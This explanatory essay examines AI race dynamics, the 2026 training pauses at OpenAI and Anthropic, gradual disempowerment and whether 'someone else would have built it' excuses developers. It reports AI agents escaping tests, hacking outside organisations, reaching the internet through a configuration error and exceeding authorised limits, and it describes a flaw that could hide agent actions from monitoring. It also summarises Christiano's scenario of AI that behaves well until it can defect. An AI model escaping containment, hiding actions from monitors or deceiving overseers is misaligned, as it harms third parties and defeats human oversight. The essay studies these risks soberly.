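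*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) studies assassination attempts, where luck often decides whether the leader lives. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off and killed eight people. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They then compared successes with failures among the attacks in which a weapon was used. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Some of the gap for autocrats could come from failed attempts making democracy less likely, since a dictator who survives one may tighten his control.

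### Chief executives

Chief executives answer to a board, shareholders and customers, so most are probably closer to elected leaders than to autocrats. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, is an exception. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 senior managers who had worked for more than one large American company. Some bought other firms wherever they went, and some cut costs. Taking into account who the managers were explained about five percentage points more of the variation in companies' return on assets.

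A manager's own influence is hard to measure because boards choose managers. A board that wants to buy other firms may hire someone known for acquisitions, and the company might have bought those firms under anyone else. To test this, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons such as death, illness or ordinary retirement in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). Company policies did not change by an unusual amount after these departures, but they did after others, when the board was more likely to have wanted a change.

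Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon gave chief executives more credit in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020). They used Danish hospital records and found that companies became less profitable while their chief executive was in hospital, but not while other senior executives were. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on skilled people, and AI companies fit both descriptions. The two findings are compatible, because a company may suffer when its chief executive is suddenly absent, yet follow much the same policies under a successor whom the board has had time to choose.

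The closest a frontier developer has come to testing what a change of leader would do was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The company took him back five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They were probably not acting only out of loyalty, because they were also about to sell shares at a high price. The episode showed that the board could not easily replace Altman, but not how differently someone else would have run OpenAI.

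A chief executive may transform a company without changing its industry much. Jones and Olken measured leaders' effects on their own countries, not on rival ones. When people in AI say they have no choice, they usually mean that their company could slow down, but others would carry on, so it would fall behind without slowing the industry.

### The claim that nobody can slow down alone

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July with 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that the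 world was in "a deadly race" that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

Few people know the industry better than the signatories. But their statement is evidence of what they expect to happen to a company that slows down, and the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated how likely they were to lose their races and how much losing would hurt them. The signatories also include people who can order a slowdown at their own companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Companies have an obvious interest in a statement that asks the government to act first, though that doesn't make the claim false.

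Anthropic had already changed its rules for the same reason. It used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Futurism quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe.

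If rivals would carry on in the same way whether or not Anthropic paused, a pause would remove one company's risky models and leave everyone else's unchanged. A pause would make the world less safe only if a careful company does some good by staying at the frontier, for instance by improving its rivals' practices or doing safety research that requires the latest models. Anthropic believes it does both.

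### What companies did anyway

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI paused some of its training. Its AI agents had escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, but continued with smaller ones, other research and its products. It restarted one of the largest runs on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

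The new precautions may burden OpenAI more than the two-week pause did, because they use computing power for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI wanted to detect worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, which according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. It resumed on 1 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including some that would have let them reach the internet,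 and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause hurt the company's competitive position and that it doesn't know whether its rivals keep to comparable standards.

OpenAI also shelved a product launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision in late September. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement to its main product.

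Anthropic took similar steps in the summer. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Earlier, between February and June, it had kept a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

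Anthropic's largest slowdown was still under way in December. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

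According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. But smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

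In September Amodei also promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. In October a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work.

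Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan at that point. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, run a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

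### Did rivals pull ahead?

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases are weak evidence about the effect of the pauses, because companies begin work on a model long before they release it. If a rival gained from the days OpenAI lost in September, the gain might not appear in a released model until 2027.

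Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, 11 days is about an eighth of the gap and six weeks is about half. The real loss is smaller in both cases, since some work continued. A company that paused as Anthropic has could therefore fall from first place to second, but it probably wouldn't drop out of the race.

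Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for delaying a new model. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that it had put off pretraining the model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that many index funds had to buy the shares that day, so we can't say how much of the rise came from the essay. A fall would have been much better evidence that the market forces AI companies to move quickly.

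The episodes show that a company can slow down by itself, at least briefly. They are weaker evidence about whether one could slow down alone for long enough to let society prepare, which mattered most to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. No company has tried that. OpenAI restarted within days or weeks each time, and Anthropic has so far promised only a delay that would leave it close to its rivals. A six-week pause may do a company little harm, while a two-year pause may do it severe damage.

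### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks a company can change its industry without stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes the others to adopt them. Rivals can copy its published safety research. Its reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry, and its reputation attracts employees other companies also want.

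Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Outsiders can follow the case of the evaluators, where Altman almost immediately promised to match Anthropic, but delivery has been slower.

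Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, even though the company has made many mistakes.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps show what must be true for him to be right. When no team knows anyone's capability, and μ and *e* are both 1, four teams each choose a safety level of 1/4 and five teams each choose 1/5. So a fifth team makes everyone less careful just by entering. But suppose the fifth team's example leads recruits and customers to reward care. Any team then gains *r* for complete safety and proportionally less for partial safety, whether or not it wins. A team that cuts safety by ε now loses an extra ε*r*, and the five teams settle on a level of 1/5 + *r*.

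So the newcomer makes the field safer if *r* is above 0.05, a twentieth of what a safe victory is worth. That threshold is low, and Amodei's stories about recruitment make it believable that *r* exceeds it. But with *r* at 0.1, the newcomer only lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 70 per cent, and the chance doesn't reach zero until *r* is 0.8. The model also doesn't represent time, so it leaves out the acceleration that Amodei concedes.

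Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, makes both of these objections in his reply to the essay. He says Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which induces other companies to run both races. That might be worthwhile if the "top" were safe enough, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate. He also thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can pull others upwards from second place, so the strategy does not require it to lead.

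Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but suspects that it may lead other companies to overestimate how much people in general care about whatever Anthropic values, because candidates who want a job there have a reason to praise it. He also calls the promise on evaluators excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that when METR published findings in November about the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

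The disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz depends on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals and how much it improves their conduct, neither of which anyone has measured. It also depends on what level of safety is enough, because a company can make its industry safer than it would otherwise have been and still be helping it toward a very dangerous outcome.

### Why did they slow down?

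Companies might pause for reasons that have little to do with concern for the public. If so, we should not expect them to pause again when those reasons are absent.

A comfortable lead is one reason a company might pause, and Anthropic's policy since February has openly made a pause depend on having such a lead. This could explain why Anthropic held back Mythos when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. A lead explains OpenAI's pauses less well, because they began when something had gone wrong, and rivals were close enough that Anthropic released a strong new model during the second pause.

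Fear of legal liability fits OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's measures in August much better. Each company had learned that its models had broken into other people's computers. If it had changed nothing and the models had done it again, it would have struggled to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But no incident preceded Anthropic's delay in November, and the law did not require OpenAI to stop training altogether.

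Companies have a selfish reason to wait for better security, even if no outsider would get hurt. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, so Anthropic protects its own investment by securing them first. Customers would also notice if GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions. These precautions resemble the tests that stop a coding assistant from deleting files, which competition already rewards. The alignment work is harder to classify as self-interested or not, because it protects strangers as well as customers. Self-interest would explain a long delay much less well if customers couldn't see the danger.

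*Same Song, New Ticker* suggests that Anthropic's warnings help to sell its shares. It finds that the warnings tend to fall close to the company's product launches and financial events, though it acknowledges that it can't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic launched products or raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to one of these events. The essay also came 11 days after the shares went on sale, and Anthropic had presented the delay to investors beforehand as a risk.

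Public offerings can just as easily discourage restraint. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that AI stocks fell in September after the leading companies called for a slowdown, and regards the market as a strong incentive to keep going. Altman said that month that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. If investors came to favor a company for being careful, Amodei could fairly answer that this is how the race to the top works, and that he never claimed it needed pure motives.

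A more basic reason to doubt Anthropic's delay is that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it begins. *Same Song, New Ticker* raises this objection but still argues that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Rivals would need stronger evidence than that before slowing down in return. METR's staff at Anthropic could in principle confirm the delay, if the company lets METR publish the dates.

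## Does automation loosen people's hold on the institutions they run?

OpenAI's employees could bring Altman back in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. Most institutions depend on people in this way. Firms need workers and customers, and states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Competition may push institutions towards results that nobody wants, but so far they have had to keep enough people alive, capable and willing to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this limit.

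Kulveit and colleagues think people influence institutions in two ways. People can act deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions need them, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate this because we have never seen a society without it. If machines can do the work better or more cheaply, firms and states that replace people will outcompete those that don't. Deliberate action then weakens too, since a strike can't hurt a firm that has no workers. People as a whole could lose the ability to command resources or influence events even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

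### Wages, taxes and ideas

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People therefore do much of the work and, through their spending, decide much of what gets made. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI might also take over the tasks they would move to. Students who expect this may not train for a threatened profession, which would leave employers short of skilled people and make them turn to AI sooner.

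Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

The argument about the state draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who held that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they needed taxes and military service from them. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which automated forces might never do. The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can become more independent of their citizens.

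The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and remained one. So a state can stop depending on its citizens' taxes and still answer to them. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so their experience tests only part of the argument.

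Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and spread material themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. People still did most of the spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues call the harm small, but they think Sydney may be an early case of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

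### How one loss leads to another

The three systems can keep each other in check, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can just as easily run the other way. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and any favourable rules they won would bring them more money to spend on influence.

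Even if taxes fully replace the wages that workers lose to automation, the workers can lose bargaining power. Suppose an economy produces an income of 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners of capital. Automation then triples the total to 300, all of which goes to the owners. A 20 per cent tax would be enough to give the former workers the 60 they had before. But employers paid them because they needed their work, while the government would be paying them by choice. If it later cut the payment, the former workers couldn't go on strike, and the government would lose no income tax when they became poorer.

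Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of protecting people away from the economy and onto the state, which by then also depends less on its citizens. A similar problem arises in culture, where a government that polices AI-made propaganda may protect voters from manipulation but also gains power over what they read.

### Critch's automated companies

Kulveit and colleagues were building on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. Such a process is close to a structural force as defined earlier, but Critch also emphasises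 how it corrects deviations.

In his main example, the "production web", companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities soon trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

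Critch then retells the story with the steps rearranged. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. If one company in the web brought back its human managers, it would slow down and lose business to its rivals.

These stories illustrate a robust process but can't show that one exists, because Critch chose all the endings. Automating a company also doesn't by itself turn it against people. A company with no employees could be as efficient as its rivals and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who need drinking water and so have a reason to protect it. Critch supposes that the companies really pursue whatever goals their software picked up when developers trained it to be productive. Replacing any one company would then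 leave the process intact, but replacing them all with companies whose AI reliably served its owners might not. Critch recommends working on both the goals of individual systems and the competition between them.

### Christiano's two endings

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had put such faulty goals at the centre of *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force that has to reduce reported crime can prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them. Machine learning makes it easier to hit measurable targets by trial and error, but helps much less with aims that are hard to measure. Companies might therefore raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces might create a false sense of security.

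In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would fix the worst measures for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for them to understand. He expects the public to demand reform, but thinks the demands will mostly be badly aimed, and that any country that really slows down will fall behind.

His other ending is more sudden. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well at first because doing so would earn them more responsibility. They would stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. The change could also be quiet, such as when a general gives an order and the automated forces ignore it.

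In Christiano's account, developers fail to make AI do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers succeed. Both expect the change to be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined handing work to 100 billion AI workers. AIs would then be doing almost everything in the world, and they would oppose a return to the old arrangement.

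### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, wrote the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that wages may disappear but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. Those owners can have AI invest for them, and as the main customers they will also influence what culture AI produces. Davidson admits that few people own much capital, so he expects power to become extremely unequal, but he does not expect all humans to lose it.

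He also asks how the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control of AI that does what they want. The AI would warn them of the danger and could help them negotiate a way out. These leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. He guesses that a disaster in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

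Kulveit answered in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders in the first case wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

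Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. The monarchy is good evidence that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but it gives little support to the idea that the holder won't notice the loss.

The same disagreement applies to voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep such powers after losing real influence, but adds that dependence on AI need not lead to this. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence.

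Davidson has the stronger case about the people at the top, since Kulveit and colleagues never show in detail how those people would lose control of obedient AI. But the claim that most people would lose their bargaining power needs much weaker assumptions, and Davidson largely accepts it.

### Would people notice?

Kulveit and colleagues raise this question themselves and answer that pressure on each system spreads to the others, so when people try to protect their jobs through politics, companies will also use their wealth to influence it. That explains why people might fail to stop the process, but it doesn't explain why they would fail to see it.

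Jedlička's central criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI before and during its spread, and thinks the most serious disruption could come from their reactions to its expected arrival as well as from AI itself. The criticism applies less to Christiano, who expects opposition but doubts it will work.

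There are some signs of a political reaction. *What is Work For?* (2026) uses survey data to sort workers into four groups by what they value in a job. In two of the groups, workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them tended to favour redistribution more. The link was weak, and a survey taken at one time can't show that fear of AI caused the support for redistribution.

People might also notice the change and not object. Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and imagined a world in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. Those who warn of a loss of control then sound like political enemies. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

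Sharma, McCain and colleagues provide a little evidence about such preferences in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their values. Some users, for example, had Claude write all their romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

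Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different users were sending it. Users also gave moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team has interests on both sides.

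### Measuring a loss of influence

Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, and a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without any institution depending less on people. The main attempt to quantify the institutional argument is a simulation in Sahoo (2026), *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. It models governments that concentrate on visible crises, hand more decisions to AI and gradually lose the expertise to take those decisions back. The simulated governments pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people can formally contest decisions and some attention is reserved for less visible problems.

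Such dates depend heavily on the rates a modeller chooses. If a government loses 5 per cent of its remaining expertise each year and can't recover once half has gone, it reaches that point in 13 to 14 years. At 2.5 per cent it takes about 27 years, and if the government retrains people fast enough to replace the expertise it loses, it never gets there. No government uses AGI, so nobody has measured these rates for one that does.

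Current data on delegation to AI are patchy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) describes organisations as rapidly deploying AI agents. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people using its Claude app handed over a whole task with little discussion in 39 per cent of conversations, up from 27 per cent about eight months earlier. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of use involved automating a task. These figures show that people delegate a lot of work, but they don't measure whether people still decide what work to do. For example, an accounts department may let AI process every invoice and still choose its suppliers.

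Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends unsupervised and its role in drafting laws. They would also track labour's share of income and the complexity of legislation, which are harder to interpret. By many estimates, labour's share in the United States began falling around 2000, long before companies had AI that could replace many workers, and laws were growing more complicated even earlier.

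The strongest evidence would come from attempts to take work back from AI. If a ministry switched off its AI and found that nobody could run the benefits system, its officials would have lost real control, regardless of their legal authority. The argument about the state would gain support if a government raised less tax from wages and then repeatedly ignored its voters. So far the tests have been small. OpenAI's staff kept the company running during its 11-day pause, though they still had less capable models to help them.

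## Is it an excuse that someone else would have built it?

People still decide what AI companies build. When others ask them to defend a decision, many answer that somebody else would have built the same thing. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The outcome would have come about whatever I did.
2. So my act made no difference.
3. So I did nothing wrong, and if I am more careful than whoever would have taken my place, I did some good.

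People in other industries have argued this way too. In 2016 Members of Parliament wanted Britain to stop selling arms to Saudi Arabia because of allegations that Saudi forces were using them for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would quickly take over the sales, with fewer scruples. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) cite his reply alongside a remark by Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron. Fastow thought Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but he said this was no more an excuse than a murderer's claim that someone else would have killed the victim.

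Barnett and colleagues come close to making the whole argument about AI when they hold that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But if people can hasten automation, their actions affect when it comes. So even if automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that an engineer should help. Barnett and colleagues separately claim that sooner is better, partly because automated research could find cures that lengthen billions of lives.

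That claim is sensitive to even a tiny increase in danger. About 30 million people die every six months. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of deaths, having it six months earlier would save 3 million people. A disaster that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion, so if hurrying made such a disaster more likely by just 0.04 percentage points, it would cost as many lives on average as it saved. Even if AI ended death altogether, an increase of about 0.4 points would cancel the gain. (This leaves out the other benefits of AI, such as greater wealth, but it also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.)

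### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, he can't find work, and his wife's job keeps her away from their small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the research will continue if George refuses, and that the job would then go to a man who would pursue the work more enthusiastically.

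Utilitarians judge acts by their overall consequences, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams doubted this answer, and he objected even more to the idea that it was obviously right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what we fail to stop others doing. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments he has built his life around, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do.

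A utilitarian can answer that by refusing, George would put his own innocence ahead of the lives of the people the weapons might kill. If the other chemist really would have speeded up the work, George's refusal does nothing for them. I think both sides are partly right, because one is asking which choice leads to less harm and the other is asking what George becomes responsible for if he accepts.

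Jonathan Glover discussed a similar scientist in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He took consequences more seriously than Williams did, but thought people who argue that someone else would do it anyway often misjudge them. A respected scientist who takes the job makes it easier for the next one to accept, and one who refuses may encourage others to refuse.

Glover also showed how a large harm can go uncounted if everyone ignores small effects. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers at lunch, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so the next time each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that a difference too small to notice still counts. A company that speeds up AI by a few days therefore can't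 disregard that effect because it is small.

### How complete is the replacement?

Simultaneous discovery makes it plausible that someone else would have built capable AI in general, but people usually face narrower choices. For example, an engineer decides whether to join a particular project this year.

Suppose a researcher refuses to work on frontier AI. Companies have to offer slightly more to attract someone else, and at the higher salary they hire slightly fewer people. In the standard model of supply and demand, the industry ends up smaller by

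*D*/(*D* + *S*)

of a researcher, where *D* is how strongly hiring falls as salaries rise and *S* is how strongly higher salaries attract people to the field. If *D* and *S* are equal, each refusal removes half a researcher. If *S* is four times *D*, it removes a fifth.

Someone who turns down a job is fully replaced only in extreme cases, such as when companies would hire the same number of people at any salary. Frontier AI could be fairly close to this if computing power is the bottleneck, because a company with a fixed number of chips may want a fixed number of people to use them. But researchers are assumed to be interchangeable in the model, and the second-best candidate for an important job may be noticeably worse at it.

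If a company left the field, its rivals would replace only part of its work. They could hire its staff and rent its chips, so AI progress would slow by less than the company's share of the work. But they would need time to absorb both, and some of the staff might quit AI altogether.

### Justification, excuse and mitigation

Even if someone else would have built exactly the same system, that would not make building it innocent. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who offers a *justification* accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong, as when a passer-by breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire. Someone who offers an *excuse* admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame, for instance because someone had drugged them. *Mitigation* is weaker than either. A nurse who makes a mistake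 at the end of a double shift may deserve some blame, but less than a rested nurse would.

"Someone else would have done it" is not an excuse in this sense. Fastow knew what he was doing and could have refused, no matter how many other accountants were willing to take his place. The claim also does little to reduce blame. Great pressure can reduce blame because it makes refusing harder, but a willing replacement usually makes refusing easier, since the employer has less reason to punish a refusal.

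The fact that someone else would have built a system can, however, form part of a justification for building it. How much it helps depends on the kind of wrong. If a contract killer takes a job because a crueller one would otherwise get it, the victim still has a complaint against the killer. Most AI development is more like building a dam or flying an aeroplane over a city, because it puts people at risk without aiming to hurt them. We normally judge such acts partly by comparing the danger with what would have happened otherwise. A developer is therefore entitled to argue that someone else would have built the system, but then has to show that this would have been more dangerous.

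### Six months sooner and one point safer

Suppose a company is deciding whether to develop AI. If it stays out, other developers will build a dangerous system within a few years, with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it enters, the system will arrive six months sooner, but the chance will be 9 per cent. The numbers are invented, but Amodei's defence of Anthropic rests on this kind of trade-off.

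Taken at face value, the figures favour entering. For someone who would live another 40 years after the system arrived if it did no harm, an extra percentage point in the chance of survival adds 1 per cent of 40 years, or 146 days, on average. But they also have a 9 per cent chance of dying six months earlier than they otherwise would have, which subtracts about 16 days on average.

The hard part is justifying the 9 per cent. If the company counted only its own good influence, it left out what researchers and governments would have done with the extra six months. Suppose their work would have cut the danger by a fifth, from 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent. Without that work, the company's influence would cut the 12.5 per cent by a tenth, to 11.25 per cent, so entering would have made the world more dangerous. Entry reduces the danger only if the work lost with those six months would have cut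 it by less than a tenth.

The company could also be wrong about its influence. If its arrival mainly frightened rivals into hurrying, the chance of disaster might rise to 12 per cent. With a probability *q* that the true figure is 9 rather than 12, the average is 12 − 3*q*, which is below 10 only if *q* is more than two-thirds. So the founders would have to be more than two-thirds sure that their company would lower the risk. Nobody has measured its effect, and the founders could become very rich if they decide that it would help.

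The replaceability argument can also weaken a careful company's claim to be doing good. If an equally careful company would have entered in its place, its entry neither brings the danger forward nor reduces it. A company can't excuse the harm it does by saying another company would have done the same, and still take credit for the good, unless it has some reason to think its replacement would have been worse.

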